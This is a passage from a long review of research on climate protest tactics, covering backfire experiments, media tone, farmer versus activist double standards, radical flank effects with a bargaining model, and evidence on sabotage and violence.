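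Differences between countries might account for the French result, but these studies differ in too many other ways to tell. Differences between voters within a country are easier to test, and they explain little. Mannoni found that right-wing Italians cared less about the environment, as expected, but that the article affected them no differently from left-wing Italians. Feinberg and colleagues had found much the same in their American experiments. Joly and colleagues summarise an exception, an American study by Dylan Bugden. In that study, reading about peaceful protest or civil disobedience raised support for the climate movement compared with a control group, but only among Democrats and Independents who accepted that humans cause climate change.

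Some of the "no effect" results may be due to small samples. Mannoni could afford to survey about a thousand people, enough to detect a change of around ten percentage points. If the museum protests reduced support for climate policy by two or three points, she would probably have missed it, while the French team, with eight times as many people, might have found it. A small backfire could therefore exist but go undetected in most experiments.

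Italians had also been reading about such protests for two years. Mannoni counted 60 attacks on artworks worldwide between May 2022 and August 2024, with more in Italy than anywhere else. By the time she ran her experiment, people may have already made up their minds about the environment, and one more article could only remind them of the protests. Earlier news apparently affected the answers in Germany too. Of the people who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said mistakenly that the activists had blocked the street, probably because they had heard so much about road blocks. Such mistakes make the groups look more alike than they should.

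Mayrhofer and colleagues expect annoyance to wear off as protests are repeated, but it could equally build up, and a one-off experiment cannot show which happens. Kenward and Brick's survey, which followed people through the London blockades of April 2019, found that the public became more divided but that support did not fall on average.

### Does the wording of the news matter?

Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who worked with Berglund on Just Stop Oil, and his colleagues tested whether disliking protesters turns people against their cause. In experiments covering climate change, racial justice and abortion, they varied how reports presented the protesters. Davis said in 2022 that less flattering reports lowered support for the protesters but had no effect on support for their demands.

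This directly challenges the causal chain that Feinberg and colleagues proposed, in which dislike of the protesters spreads to the cause. Both sets of results can be right if the act itself damages support for the cause in a way that harsh wording doesn't. Blocking an ambulance, for example, might make people doubt the judgement of anyone who shares the blockaders' aims, whereas a sneering headline mostly reveals the newspaper's attitude.

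Bechtoldt and colleagues also varied the report's tone, giving half their participants a neutral version and half a negative one. Those who read the negative version rated the activists less acceptable (47 out of 100, compared with 52) and gave slightly less to charity (20.2% of their earnings, compared with 22.9%). The 2.6 percentage point difference in donations was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052, against a threshold of 0.05). Without adjustment for participants' backgrounds and values, the result was further from significance. Hostile coverage may reduce donations a little, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

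The researchers also tested a possible remedy by asking some participants to write about why the activists had behaved as they did, and others to write about how. Thinking about the reasons made no measurable difference to donations. One might expect it to help, since activists often complain that reporters focus on protesters' use of glue and neglect the climate.

Having a scientist endorse or join a protest doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) told 2,856 Americans about a protest against oil and gas drilling, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part in it. The scientist's involvement didn't reduce support for drilling, make people more supportive of the activists or make the protest seem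 less radical. It didn't damage the scientist's credibility either.

In Vandeweerdt's trial of 100 articles, neither what the activists did nor how journalists reported it made much detectable difference to readers' attitudes. Each article had only about 26 readers, too few to compare individual articles, but the trial could have detected a large, consistent difference between sympathetic and hostile coverage, for example. Together with the donation experiment, this suggests that the tone of a single article matters less than campaigners and press officers tend to assume. Years of hostile coverage might have a larger effect, but none of these experiments can measure that.

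### The same act for a different cause

Farmers also block roads, often to oppose environmental rules, and the public tends to be more sympathetic to them. In an Italian poll in February 2024, 77% of respondents supported the farmers who were then blocking roads with tractors, while 22% supported climate activists. Mannoni, who cites the figures, notes that the climate campaign had gone on for much longer, which may have made people less patient with it.

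In *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025) tested the double standard by attributing the same acts to different groups. In June 2023 they gave 2,528 Dutch people two short descriptions of protests against the government's climate plans. Each description randomly identified the protesters as farmers or climate activists. They had demonstrated on the Malieveld (a field in The Hague set aside for legal protest), obstructed a highway or vandalised state property. In some versions they had also assaulted police officers.

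Respondents supported disruptive protests by farmers in 31% of cases and those by climate activists in 15%. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), average support was 0.12 higher for farmers than for climate activists. Blocking a highway lowered support by 0.07 compared with a legal demonstration, a smaller difference than the one between the two groups. Vandalism lowered support by 0.15.

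De Kleer and colleagues write that the public punishes climate activists more than farmers for the same actions, but their figures suggest a slightly different reading. Moving the protest from a field to a highway brought about the same penalty for both groups, with no statistically significant difference. People already rated climate activists lower when they protested in the field. In the same survey, people said they liked farmers more than climate activists, even in cities.

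This may not all be bias. The farmers wanted less climate policy and the activists wanted more, so it is reasonable for someone who agrees with the farmers to view their protest more favourably. Left-leaning respondents favoured the activists' protest only slightly, while right-leaning respondents showed a stronger preference for the farmers'. On average, right-leaning respondents mildly supported farmers blocking a highway (0.56, where 0.5 is neutral) and were neutral about farmers attacking police officers, which is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to disruption.

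The researchers also read 880 articles from two Dutch newspapers and scored their tone from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Newspaper | Climate activists | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| *NRC*, a broadsheet with centre-left readers | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| *De Telegraaf*, a tabloid with more right-leaning readers | −0.45 | −0.06 |

Each newspaper was harder on the group its readers liked less. The difference in coverage predated the survey, which is consistent with newspapers shaping opinion, but editors may also have been giving readers what they wanted. De Kleer and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. A single hostile article had little effect in the British experiments, so it would take a great many to produce a gap this wide.

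People who intended to vote for a right-wing populist party opposed every kind of climate protest in the experiment, including the legal one on the Malieveld. This is the most discouraging result for climate activists choosing between tactics, because they could give up road blocks entirely and still not win these voters over.

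## How a radical group can help or harm moderate ones

Someone who reads about a roadblock may think better or worse of a group that had nothing to do with it. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines explains that these effects involve three parties: radicals, moderates, and outsiders such as donors, voters or officials, whose views of what is legitimate determine who counts as radical. Haines was the first to study these effects systematically, beginning with how they influence funding.

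### Donations to the civil rights movement

In his 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, Haines disputed the common belief that black militants in the 1960s had provoked a white backlash and so damaged the civil rights movement. If they had, outsiders should have given less money to the moderates. He collected figures on what seven organisations received from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government between 1952 and 1970. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, lists the seven in Haines's order, from moderate to radical. The National Urban League and the NAACP were the most moderate, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) the most radical.

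The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957. Income for the movement as a whole grew dramatically in the 1960s, but CORE's and SNCC's generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He made a similar argument about Congress, which met old NAACP demands during a racial crisis by passing the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. He thought officials had chosen the moderate option because there was a radical alternative.

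The donations are good evidence that support for moderates didn't collapse, but their timing doesn't show that radicals caused the increase. The moderates' income began rising three years before SNCC existed. The Black Panthers, whom Morgan names among the radicals in Haines's argument about legislation, formed in October 1966, after both laws had passed.

Donors also had other reasons to give more. In 1959 there was still no sign that Congress would pass a serious civil rights law, according to *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), published by NCRP, an American group that monitors philanthropy. Southern segregationists ran the key Senate committees and could block any bill with a filibuster. By 1963 a strong law looked possible, so a donation had a better chance of achieving something.

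The fall in the radicals' income is easier to explain. New Politics, a socialist journal, dates SNCC's loss of liberal funding to about June 1966, when SNCC adopted the slogan "Black Power". Some of those donors may have switched to the NAACP, which would have benefited moderates but not the movement as a whole. The motives of large foundations are harder to determine. The Rockefeller Archive Center finds that the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations working in law and education. Ford might have preferred these organisations anyway, or it might have chosen them because the radicals alarmed it, and Haines's figures would be the same in either case.

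Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. This matters less than it sounds, because the records of moderates such as the NAACP were fairly complete, while two of the more radical organisations withheld part of their accounts.

A bigger problem is that a moderate organisation's income doesn't show whether it is succeeding. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) makes this objection and cites Omar Wasow's study of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s, which found that violent protest nearby led more people to vote Republican. A moderate organisation could therefore have raised more money while losing the voters it needed.

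### Contrast, attention, blame and repression

Radicals can make moderates look reasonable by contrast. Jo Freeman, who introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975, argued that lesbian and socialist feminists strengthened the bargaining position of the more conventional National Organization for Women. Chenoweth and Schock cite a study of the Texas women's movement in which moderates found it easier to appeal to politicians after publicly distancing themselves from radicals. Radical demands can have the same effect as radical tactics. Researchers have argued that the writer Bill McKibben's call to sell fossil fuel shares made milder proposals more acceptable in American debate.

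Contrast with radicals helps moderates only if outsiders can tell the groups apart. If they can't, the moderates share the blame. Grandy and Hiatt call this a comparison effect, in which the radicals' behaviour affects how people see everyone on the same side. Opponents have good reason to encourage the confusion, as Grant Shapps did when he called Labour the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. In the American anti-abortion movement, moderate organisations could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves once those groups turned to violence.

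A radical protest can help moderates even if nobody compares the groups, because it puts the issue in the news. A moderate organisation with a policy ready can then explain it to reporters and ministers. More than 140 organisations supported a ban on new oil and gas licences, so many moderate groups could have gained in this way from Just Stop Oil's protests. But radicals can also take attention from moderates, as when Just Stop Oil's small actions overshadowed the "Big One", a protest that Extinction Rebellion had designed to be acceptable.

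Repression is the least selective of these mechanisms, because a government that wants to stop a few radicals may pass laws or use police tactics that affect everyone who protests. Peaceful protesters may also lose public sympathy. The public often blames the police when they beat unarmed people, but Chenoweth and Schock note that the public is more tolerant of force against a movement it sees as violent. For that reason, some governments have planted agents in movements to start violence.

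### Bargaining, with numbers

Radicals can also improve moderates' bargaining position, because officials may deal with moderates to avoid something worse. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, a group of prominent businessmen rebuffed a federal mediator, then stepped outside and saw black demonstrators filling the pavements and shops. Within three days the city's merchants agreed to desegregation demands, according to The New Republic's *Celebrating Dr. King's Birthday*.

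Suppose a government would lose 10 units, counting both money and votes, by granting a moderate group's demand, and 6 by refusing, so it refuses. Radicals then begin blocking roads, which raises the loss from refusing to 13. The government would now do better to grant the demand, but only if that would stop the radicals.

| Situation | Cost of conceding | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
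| No disruption | 10 | 6 | Refuse |
| Disruption that a concession would end | 10 | 13 | Concede |
| Disruption that continues regardless | 17 | 13 | Refuse |

If the radicals will keep protesting either way, the government suffers the 7 in disruption whether it concedes or refuses. Refusing is still the better choice by 4, as it was before the protests. Doubling the disruption to 14 would make both choices worse by the same amount, so the gap would stay at 4.

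A concession that ends only part of the disruption can still be worth making. The government loses 13 if it refuses and 10 plus any remaining disruption if it concedes, so it should concede if less than 3 remains. The deal therefore has to end more than 4 of the 7 units of disruption, or about 57%.

Moderates gain from disruption only if a deal with them would stop most of it. Martin Luther King's organisation was leading the Birmingham demonstrations, so he could offer the merchants an end to them. Most moderate groups have no such power over radicals. They would need it to make a credible promise, but they also need distance from the radicals to look reasonable, and people will ask a group that can stop the road blocks why it hasn't already done so.

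A concession is more likely to end a radical group's protests when the group's demand is narrow. Friends of the Earth could not have called off Just Stop Oil, but ministers could expect the group to stop once they ended new oil and gas licences, because that was all it asked for. It did stop in 2025, though it came back when the government considered further extraction. Extinction Rebellion's Dutch branch suspended its daily motorway blockades after parliament voted to ask for plans on fossil fuel subsidies. A government has much less to gain from conceding to a group that demands net zero within six years, since almost any realistic concession would leave the protesters dissatisfied.

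Even a radical group that keeps its word can't guarantee that nobody will replace it. Shelef (2013), in *Democratic Inclusion and Religious Nationalists in Israel*, observes that when a radical party moderates, it leaves room for hardliners. A government that expects this will value any promise of calm less.

The government may also worry that conceding will encourage other groups to block roads. If that worry adds 4 to the harm it expects from conceding, bringing the total to 14, it refuses, even though the concession would end the disruption. Announcing the policy as an agreement with respectable moderates may reduce this worry, which is one reason officials would rather negotiate with them.

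The government may lose less by suppressing the protests than by conceding or putting up with the disruption. If a police crackdown adds a loss of 3 and clears the roads, refusing to concede brings a total loss of 9, and the government keeps its policy. A government confident that it can suppress the protests therefore has little reason to bargain with anyone. This fits the conditions that the political scientist Devashree Gupta proposed for a positive effect. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024) summarises them as requiring that outsiders recognise that the movement is divided, and that moderates be able and willing to separate themselves from the radicals. The outcome then depends on how vulnerable the government is and how much it would lose by conceding.

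*Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a study of activists who put pressure on companies, tested part of this reasoning with a formal model and an online experiment. Firms offered more to a cooperative activist when a confrontational one threatened greater harm. However, the study's design guaranteed that a firm could avoid becoming a target by agreeing to work with the cooperative activist, which real moderates struggle to promise.

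Donors in the experiment moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one to take advantage of the threat. Most civil rights donors after 1965 seem to have moved money from confrontational groups to cooperative ones. The Climate Emergency Fund is more like the donors in the experiment because it funds only disruption.

### Weak radicals and strong ones

*Strength in Weakness* argues that moderates are better off with weak radicals than powerful ones, contrary to what the bargaining example might suggest. The movement's centre looks moderate beside a weak radical group and can deny responsibility for what the group does. A strong group damages the whole movement's credibility, muddles its message and provokes a backlash.

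The evidence comes from two radical groups in the Israeli settlement movement, Gush Emunim and the Hilltop Youth. The researchers combined interviews with data on settlements and on attacks in which settlers burned mosques and destroyed property. They classed the radicals as weak in 1967–1983 and from 1997. In both periods, they found, the radicals helped expand Israeli control of land in the West Bank. When the radicals were strong, in 1990–1996, the settlers' reputation, election prospects and geographical spread suffered.

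Comparing three periods within one movement keeps the ideology and many of the people the same, but three is a very small sample. Israeli politics also changed a great deal in the early 1990s, when a Labour government came to power and signed the Oslo accords with the Palestinians. Those changes could have held back the settlers however strong their radicals were.

The theory is difficult to apply to climate groups because strength can mean different things. Just Stop Oil was weak in that it had few members and little money compared with Friends of the Earth. But it got far more newspaper coverage, so a voter who knew the movement only from the news might have thought Just Stop Oil was its main representative. In the bargaining example, a group that adds only 3 to the cost of refusing is too weak to matter, because the total of 9 is still less than 10. Moderates would do best with radicals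 who can cause a lot of trouble but can't speak for the movement, though moderates can seldom choose which radicals they get.

### Where radical groups come from

Roger Hallam began his case for mass arrest with the failure of lobbying. Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics*, pooled nine experiments with 1,663 participants to test whether failure increases support for radical tactics. The participants had a stake in a dispute, and included opponents of gas drilling and people on both sides of the arguments over abortion and immigration. According to Dolan (2022), in *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters*, each participant imagined taking part in a protest, which the researchers randomly described as conventional or radical and as a success or a failure.

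People who read that their protest had failed were more willing to take radical action, such as chaining themselves to equipment. They were also more unhappy about belonging to the group, but more eager to redouble its efforts. These seemingly contradictory reactions probably came from different people. Louis told Dolan that some activists quit, others do more of the same, and others look for new tactics. The radicalising effect was small and didn't appear for every cause. Imagining a failed protest is also milder than giving years to a campaign and losing.

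A real defeat produced a similar split. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* followed 420 supporters and 419 opponents of marriage equality in Australia's 2017 debate. The supporters, who won, became more united. The opponents divided into four groups: those who gave up, those who partly withdrew, those who carried on as before and those who wanted new methods. The last group was generally the most willing to justify radical action, but also the most willing to take conventional action.

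Activists who change their methods can choose milder ones. Louis and colleagues think that both radicalisation and deradicalisation start with people who change tactics after a failure. Both happened in Extinction Rebellion, where some members left for Just Stop Oil while the group itself gave up disruption.

*Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used a computer simulation because experiments can't easily repeat failure for years. The 1,000 simulated protesters all began with conventional tactics. At each step, an authority announced success or failure, and the protesters could persuade themselves or each other that a failure had still achieved something. Each then decided whether to protest again and how.

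In the model, when the authority announced failure 80% of the time and protesters found it hard to see any good in it, 79% ended up inactive but inclined towards radical tactics if they ever returned. Another 14% kept protesting conventionally. Active radicals never exceeded 4% as the researchers varied the failure rate and how easily individuals could reinterpret a failure. If real movements behave similarly, stubborn governments produce many disillusioned people and only a few radicals. But the model isn't independent evidence, because its settings came from the nine experiments, and it left out the personal cost of protesting and any opposing movement.

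Those few may act because they think radical tactics will work, rather than out of despair. In three studies reported in *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’*, of people in Germany, Kurds in Turkey and Scots in the UK, people were more inclined towards confrontation if they thought it was effective and legitimate. These results seem at odds with the theory, outlined in *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, that people turn to radical tactics when they feel powerless and have nothing to lose. They suggest that a failed march might radicalise people who believe a road block would have worked, while those who expect nothing from either stay at home.

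### Sabotage

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, argued for sabotage in his book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), which contains no instructions for doing so. He argued that years of peaceful protest had not stopped companies from building pipelines and power stations designed to run for decades. He wants activists to disable such equipment so that investors see new fossil fuel projects as too risky. He rules out harming people, and thinks saboteurs should target the luxuries of the rich and spare what poor people need. In 2007 he joined a campaign in Stockholm that deflated the tyres of sport utility vehicles.

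Much of Malm's case is about the radical flank effect. He argues that movements now famous for nonviolence had militants alongside them. British suffragettes burned buildings, opponents of apartheid had an armed wing, and American officials found King easier to accept because they feared the alternatives.

Chenoweth and Schock's figures seriously challenge this reading of history. They examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group active in the same country, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% of the 58 without one. A gap that size would arise by chance about 14% of the time, so it doesn't prove that armed groups do harm, but they didn't help in any version of the analysis.

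Campaigns with an armed group alongside them also drew fewer participants, about 50,000 at their peak compared with about 100,000 for other campaigns, after adjusting for population. Larger campaigns were more likely to win. Violence may frighten people away, although the researchers acknowledge that low turnout may instead lead some activists to take up arms. Their case study of South Africa in 1983–1994, a kind of example Malm favours, found that armed struggle had both helpful and harmful effects.

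An older study by William Gamson looked at 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. Groups willing to use force tended to do better than those that weren't. Force may have helped them, or they may have used it because they were already winning. Having a more militant organisation nearby did not make a less militant one more likely to succeed.

None of these studies measures what Malm proposes. Chenoweth and Schock counted armed force against people, and they counted an armed wing within a campaign only if it had killed at least one opponent, so letting down tyres or disabling an empty digger wouldn't qualify. The French survey experiment, in which extreme protests backfired, comes closer to his proposal because one of its protests damaged infrastructure. But its participants were ordinary citizens, and Malm's main audience is investors.

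Sabotage also makes bargaining difficult. Saboteurs have to work in secret, so a minister has nobody to negotiate with and no way of knowing whether a concession would end the attacks. Malm could answer that sabotage doesn't need a minister's agreement if it makes a pipeline too expensive to build. Two American activists, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, came close to testing this in 2016 and 2017, when they burned construction machinery and cut through valves on the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The pipeline was carrying oil commercially by June 2017. Two people could only delay the project, and a campaign large enough to do more would be much harder to keep secret.

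Few climate activists have taken Malm's advice to use sabotage. One reason, research on confrontation suggests, is that people only use tactics they believe are both effective and legitimate, and many who join climate groups regard nonviolence as a principle. Sabotage also conflicts with how these groups recruit and protest. Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil held public meetings, and their activists waited at the scene for the police. Saboteurs who did the same would probably be caught after their first attempt.

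## Tests of the radical flank effect in climate protest

Haines's donation figures couldn't show whether radicals had caused the moderates' gains. Experiments can test this because researchers decide who hears about the radicals. Experiments so far suggest that a radical group seldom reduces support for moderates and sometimes increases it slightly, though the largest one found no increase.

### Radical tactics compared with radical demands

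*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about and rated one activist group, then a second group from the same movement. The second group was moderate, and its description never changed. The first group came in four versions, which combined moderate or radical tactics with a moderate or radical agenda.

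The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The radical activists blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. In the radical versions, a group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, while in the moderate versions it held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year.

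Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.15 out of 100 among people who read about radical tactics and 69.31 among those who read about peaceful ones. This difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small, and the animal rights experiment found one of the same size. Participants also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate climate group's petition or attend its events. Republicans, Democrats and Independents responded similarly.

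Radical demands didn't raise support for the moderates in either experiment, although they made the group that held them very unpopular. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda lowered support for that group by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as radical tactics did. So moderates don't gain support just because another group is unpopular. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge activists by what they have done, because a group can word its aims to make a good impression.

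Radical tactics may also work better when combined with a moderate agenda. In the climate experiment, they raised support for the moderates by 5.1 points when the radical group had a moderate agenda, but by only 2.6 when its agenda was radical too. The animal rights experiment showed the same pattern. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a larger test would be worth running because Just Stop Oil combined a fairly narrow demand with provocative tactics.

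Radical tactics seem to help moderate groups mainly by making people identify with those groups more. After reading about radical tactics, people saw the moderates as less radical, felt more similar to them and supported them more. As in the research on the activist's dilemma, the researchers measured these steps but didn't manipulate them, so people may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. Participants also thought that other people approved more of the moderates. When the researchers adjusted for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on the moderates was negative, which suggests slight guilt by association even though the overall effect was positive.

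Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast obvious. Someone who hears about a roadblock in March and a petition in June may remember only that both came from climate activists. Throwing stones at cars also goes well beyond disruptive protest, so the experiment can't show what effect a peaceful sit-down on a motorway would have.

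Greater support for moderates doesn't necessarily benefit the movement as a whole. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and increased support for the moderates by 0.24. Support for the movements' wider goals, including climate policy, didn't fall.

### Moderates gain in Britain, radicals lose in America

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) had designed and run the experiments in *The Radical Flank* before those results appeared. They also wanted to know how the contrast affects the radicals. Their participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. The researchers kept the wording about each group the same, so they could compare the same peaceful group beside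 a violent group and beside another peaceful one. They compared the violent groups in the same way.

The British article, read by 485 people, was about a university that had cut back on green catering. The violent activists harassed people who showed no interest in their petition, and their demonstration injured a security guard. The American article, read by 455 people, was about opposition to fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas by cracking rock. In that article, the violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support meant willingness, rated from 1 to 7, to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts.

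| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful group, beside another peaceful group | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| Same group, beside a violent group | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Size of the gain, in standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Violent group, beside another violent group | 2.07 | 2.70 |
| Same group, beside a peaceful group | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Size of the loss, in standard deviations | 0.19 (could be chance) | 0.54 |

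The moderates therefore clearly gained support in Britain, while in the United States the radicals lost support. Dasch and colleagues point out that the American article described the groups as former allies who had split over tactics, whereas the British one mentioned no shared past. That might explain the different results, but the country, the cause and the violence also differed. Americans who were already sympathetic to environmental causes did support the moderates more when the other group was violent, but the difference between their reaction and that of less sympathetic people was small enough to be due to chance.

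The researchers found both effects in both countries when they adjusted each person's support for one group by their support for the other. This adjustment probably exaggerates the effects, because people who like one green group tend to like the other, and the violent group was far less popular than the peaceful group it replaced. Adjusting for its low score makes the moderates look more popular than participants rated them.

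Another British result doesn't fit Simpson and colleagues' explanation. Participants thought the peaceful group slightly more extreme when the other group was violent (2.32 compared with 2.08 out of 7), yet identified with it more, by 0.31 standard deviations. American participants saw no difference in how extreme it was. Identification may well matter, but people can come to identify with moderates without first seeing them as less radical.

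Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no gain for the moderates (0.03 standard deviations). The American sample also had fewer women and fewer conservatives than the British one.

Kane's sample was large enough to cast doubt on a gain as big as the British one, but far too small to detect a gain like the American one. Kane had calculated that detecting a gain that small would take 615 people in each group. By chance, the people who read about two peaceful groups were better educated than the rest.

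### The M25 survey

These experiments used invented groups. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) describes a test with real ones, based on Just Stop Oil's week of disruption on the M25. Ozden and Ostarek predicted that the protest would make people identify with and support Friends of the Earth more. YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Simpson had also led the American experiments, so the two projects weren't fully independent.

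In the survey, average support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to figures that the Climate Emergency Fund cites. In a sample of 1,415, that is a net gain of about 47 people. The survey's other finding, which is easily confused with this one, is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth.

The average rise is weak evidence of a radical flank effect because the survey had no control group. News of the blockade reached the whole country, so the researchers couldn't compare respondents with similar people who hadn't heard about it. COP27, Friends of the Earth's own campaigning or answering the first survey could also have raised support. The researchers ran only one survey before the blockade, so they can't tell whether support was already rising.

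The link with awareness is better evidence because it compares changes within individuals. For example, a person whose awareness rose from 2 to 6 on a scale while their support for Friends of the Earth rose from 4 to 5 would add to the link. A lifelong environmentalist who scored 6 on both questions both times would not, because neither score changed. Lasting differences in politics, age or education therefore can't explain the result by themselves.

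A change in some people's behaviour during that fortnight, such as following the news more closely, could still explain the result. If it did, one might expect them to become keener on climate policy too. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, apparently the study's questionnaire, includes questions on ending new oil and gas licences and paying for home insulation, among other policies. Support for these policies rose no more among people whose awareness had grown than among others, which counts in favour of a radical flank effect.

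That check is weaker than it looks because the average may hide shifts in opposite directions. Social Change Lab's own summary reported a tendency towards such polarisation, with people unsympathetic to Friends of the Earth becoming less supportive of climate policies as their awareness grew. A protest could therefore increase support for a moderate group among people who already sympathise with it, while making its opponents less supportive of the policies it wants.

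Later accounts often omit the journal paper's caution about causation. The paper's title says only that radical protests were "linked to" increases in support for moderates, but Nadel, writing in the Big Issue, described the link as causal. The Commons Library is more careful in one passage, saying that awareness "likely increased" support.

### German newspapers and their readers

Mayrhofer and colleagues looked for the effect over a longer period, using 2,376 articles from eight German news outlets and 225,121 reader comments, published between 2018 and 2023, about Last Generation and Fridays for Future. They used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and its ratings agreed well with those of human readers.

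The researchers compared how coverage of the radical Last Generation and the moderate Fridays for Future affected the stance towards Fridays for Future in the news. Over 30 days, for every ten extra articles, the odds of a more favourable stance were 20% higher if the articles were about Last Generation rather than Fridays for Future. This was because support fell after repeated coverage of Fridays for Future, while it stayed level after coverage of Last Generation. Last Generation seems at most to have reduced the press's fatigue with Fridays for Future.

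Readers were divided along political lines. Nearly all the comments came from two newspapers, the left-leaning *Zeit* and the right-leaning *Welt*, so the researchers analysed only those.

| Change in the odds of a more favourable comment | *Zeit* | *Welt* |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more articles on Last Generation in the past 30 days | +7% | −5% |
| Ten more articles on Fridays for Future in the past 30 days | −10% | +4% |

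The benefit on the left didn't last. Over the whole period, each additional 100 articles about Fridays for Future was associated with a 14% rise in the odds of a favourable comment in *Zeit*, compared with 7% for articles about Last Generation. In the news articles, the researchers found no lasting effect in either direction.

People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, and some accounts may be automated, so these figures are weak evidence of what the average German thinks. They do match the polarisation in the M25 survey. But Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, which suggests the split may depend on how partisan news outlets present the groups.

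### Experiments that found no gain

The French experiment with 8,001 people is the most serious challenge to a positive effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme protests reduced support for climate policy, with no evidence that they raised support for a more moderate climate group. If the five groups of participants were equal in size and everyone rated the moderate group, the study had a more than 90% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found, so sample size is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

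The comparison each study used may matter more. Simpson and colleagues compared a radical group with a peaceful one, while the French team compared extreme protests with a control condition. Reading about any second group might change how people see the first.

In Berlin, Joly and colleagues found that moving a protest from a park to a road didn't change feelings towards Fridays for Future. This is weaker evidence against a radical flank effect, because feelings towards Last Generation didn't change either. Germans had already read a lot about both groups, so one more report may not have been enough to change their views.

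### Keeping a distance from the radicals

*They're going too far* offers one reason why results vary. It reports a preregistered experiment in Austria with 1,407 adults who weren't activists, representative of the country by age, gender and region. A radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. Participants then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, the sequence Simpson and colleagues had proposed.

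The moderates in the American experiments gained support without commenting on the radicals, so moderates may not always need to criticize radicals publicly. But nobody in those experiments tried to present the two groups as one. Outside experiments, ministers and newspapers have good reason to do so, and staying silent may work less well for moderates.

Distancing has drawbacks that the experiment didn't measure. It can strain relations between groups that need each other, and it makes it harder for moderates to promise a government that a deal would end the disruption. A moderate group can limit the damage by criticising the tactic while repeating the demand. This would be consistent with the University of Hamburg's advice for radical and moderate groups to emphasise the grievances they share.

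### When radicals help and when they harm

In 2025, Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on radical flank effects. According to the University of Hamburg's summary, they found many positive effects and concluded that negative effects are more likely when radicals use violence. Radicals can help without being popular, but only if the public finds their concerns understandable and their actions morally tolerable.

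The experiments don't show the expected pattern for violence.

| Experiment | What the radicals did | Change in support for the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Joly and colleagues | Blocked a road | None detected |
| French experiment | Occupied a building, blocked transport or damaged infrastructure | No gain detected |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Damaged property, threw stones at cars | +0.14 standard deviations |
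| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Rioted and vandalised a house | +0.16 (could be chance) |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Harassed people and injured a guard | +0.50 |
| Kane | Same as in the British study | +0.03 (could be chance) |

Support for moderates rose most clearly in experiments where the radicals were violent, but this doesn't mean that violence helps. These experiments named the peaceful group and described its conduct separately, which made it easy not to blame that group for the violence. Outside an experiment, people may blame peaceful groups too. Dasch and colleagues cite a study of anti-austerity protests in Barcelona, where an unexpected riot reduced support for the movement as a whole. Violence also invites repression, which surveys of attitudes towards moderates would not measure.

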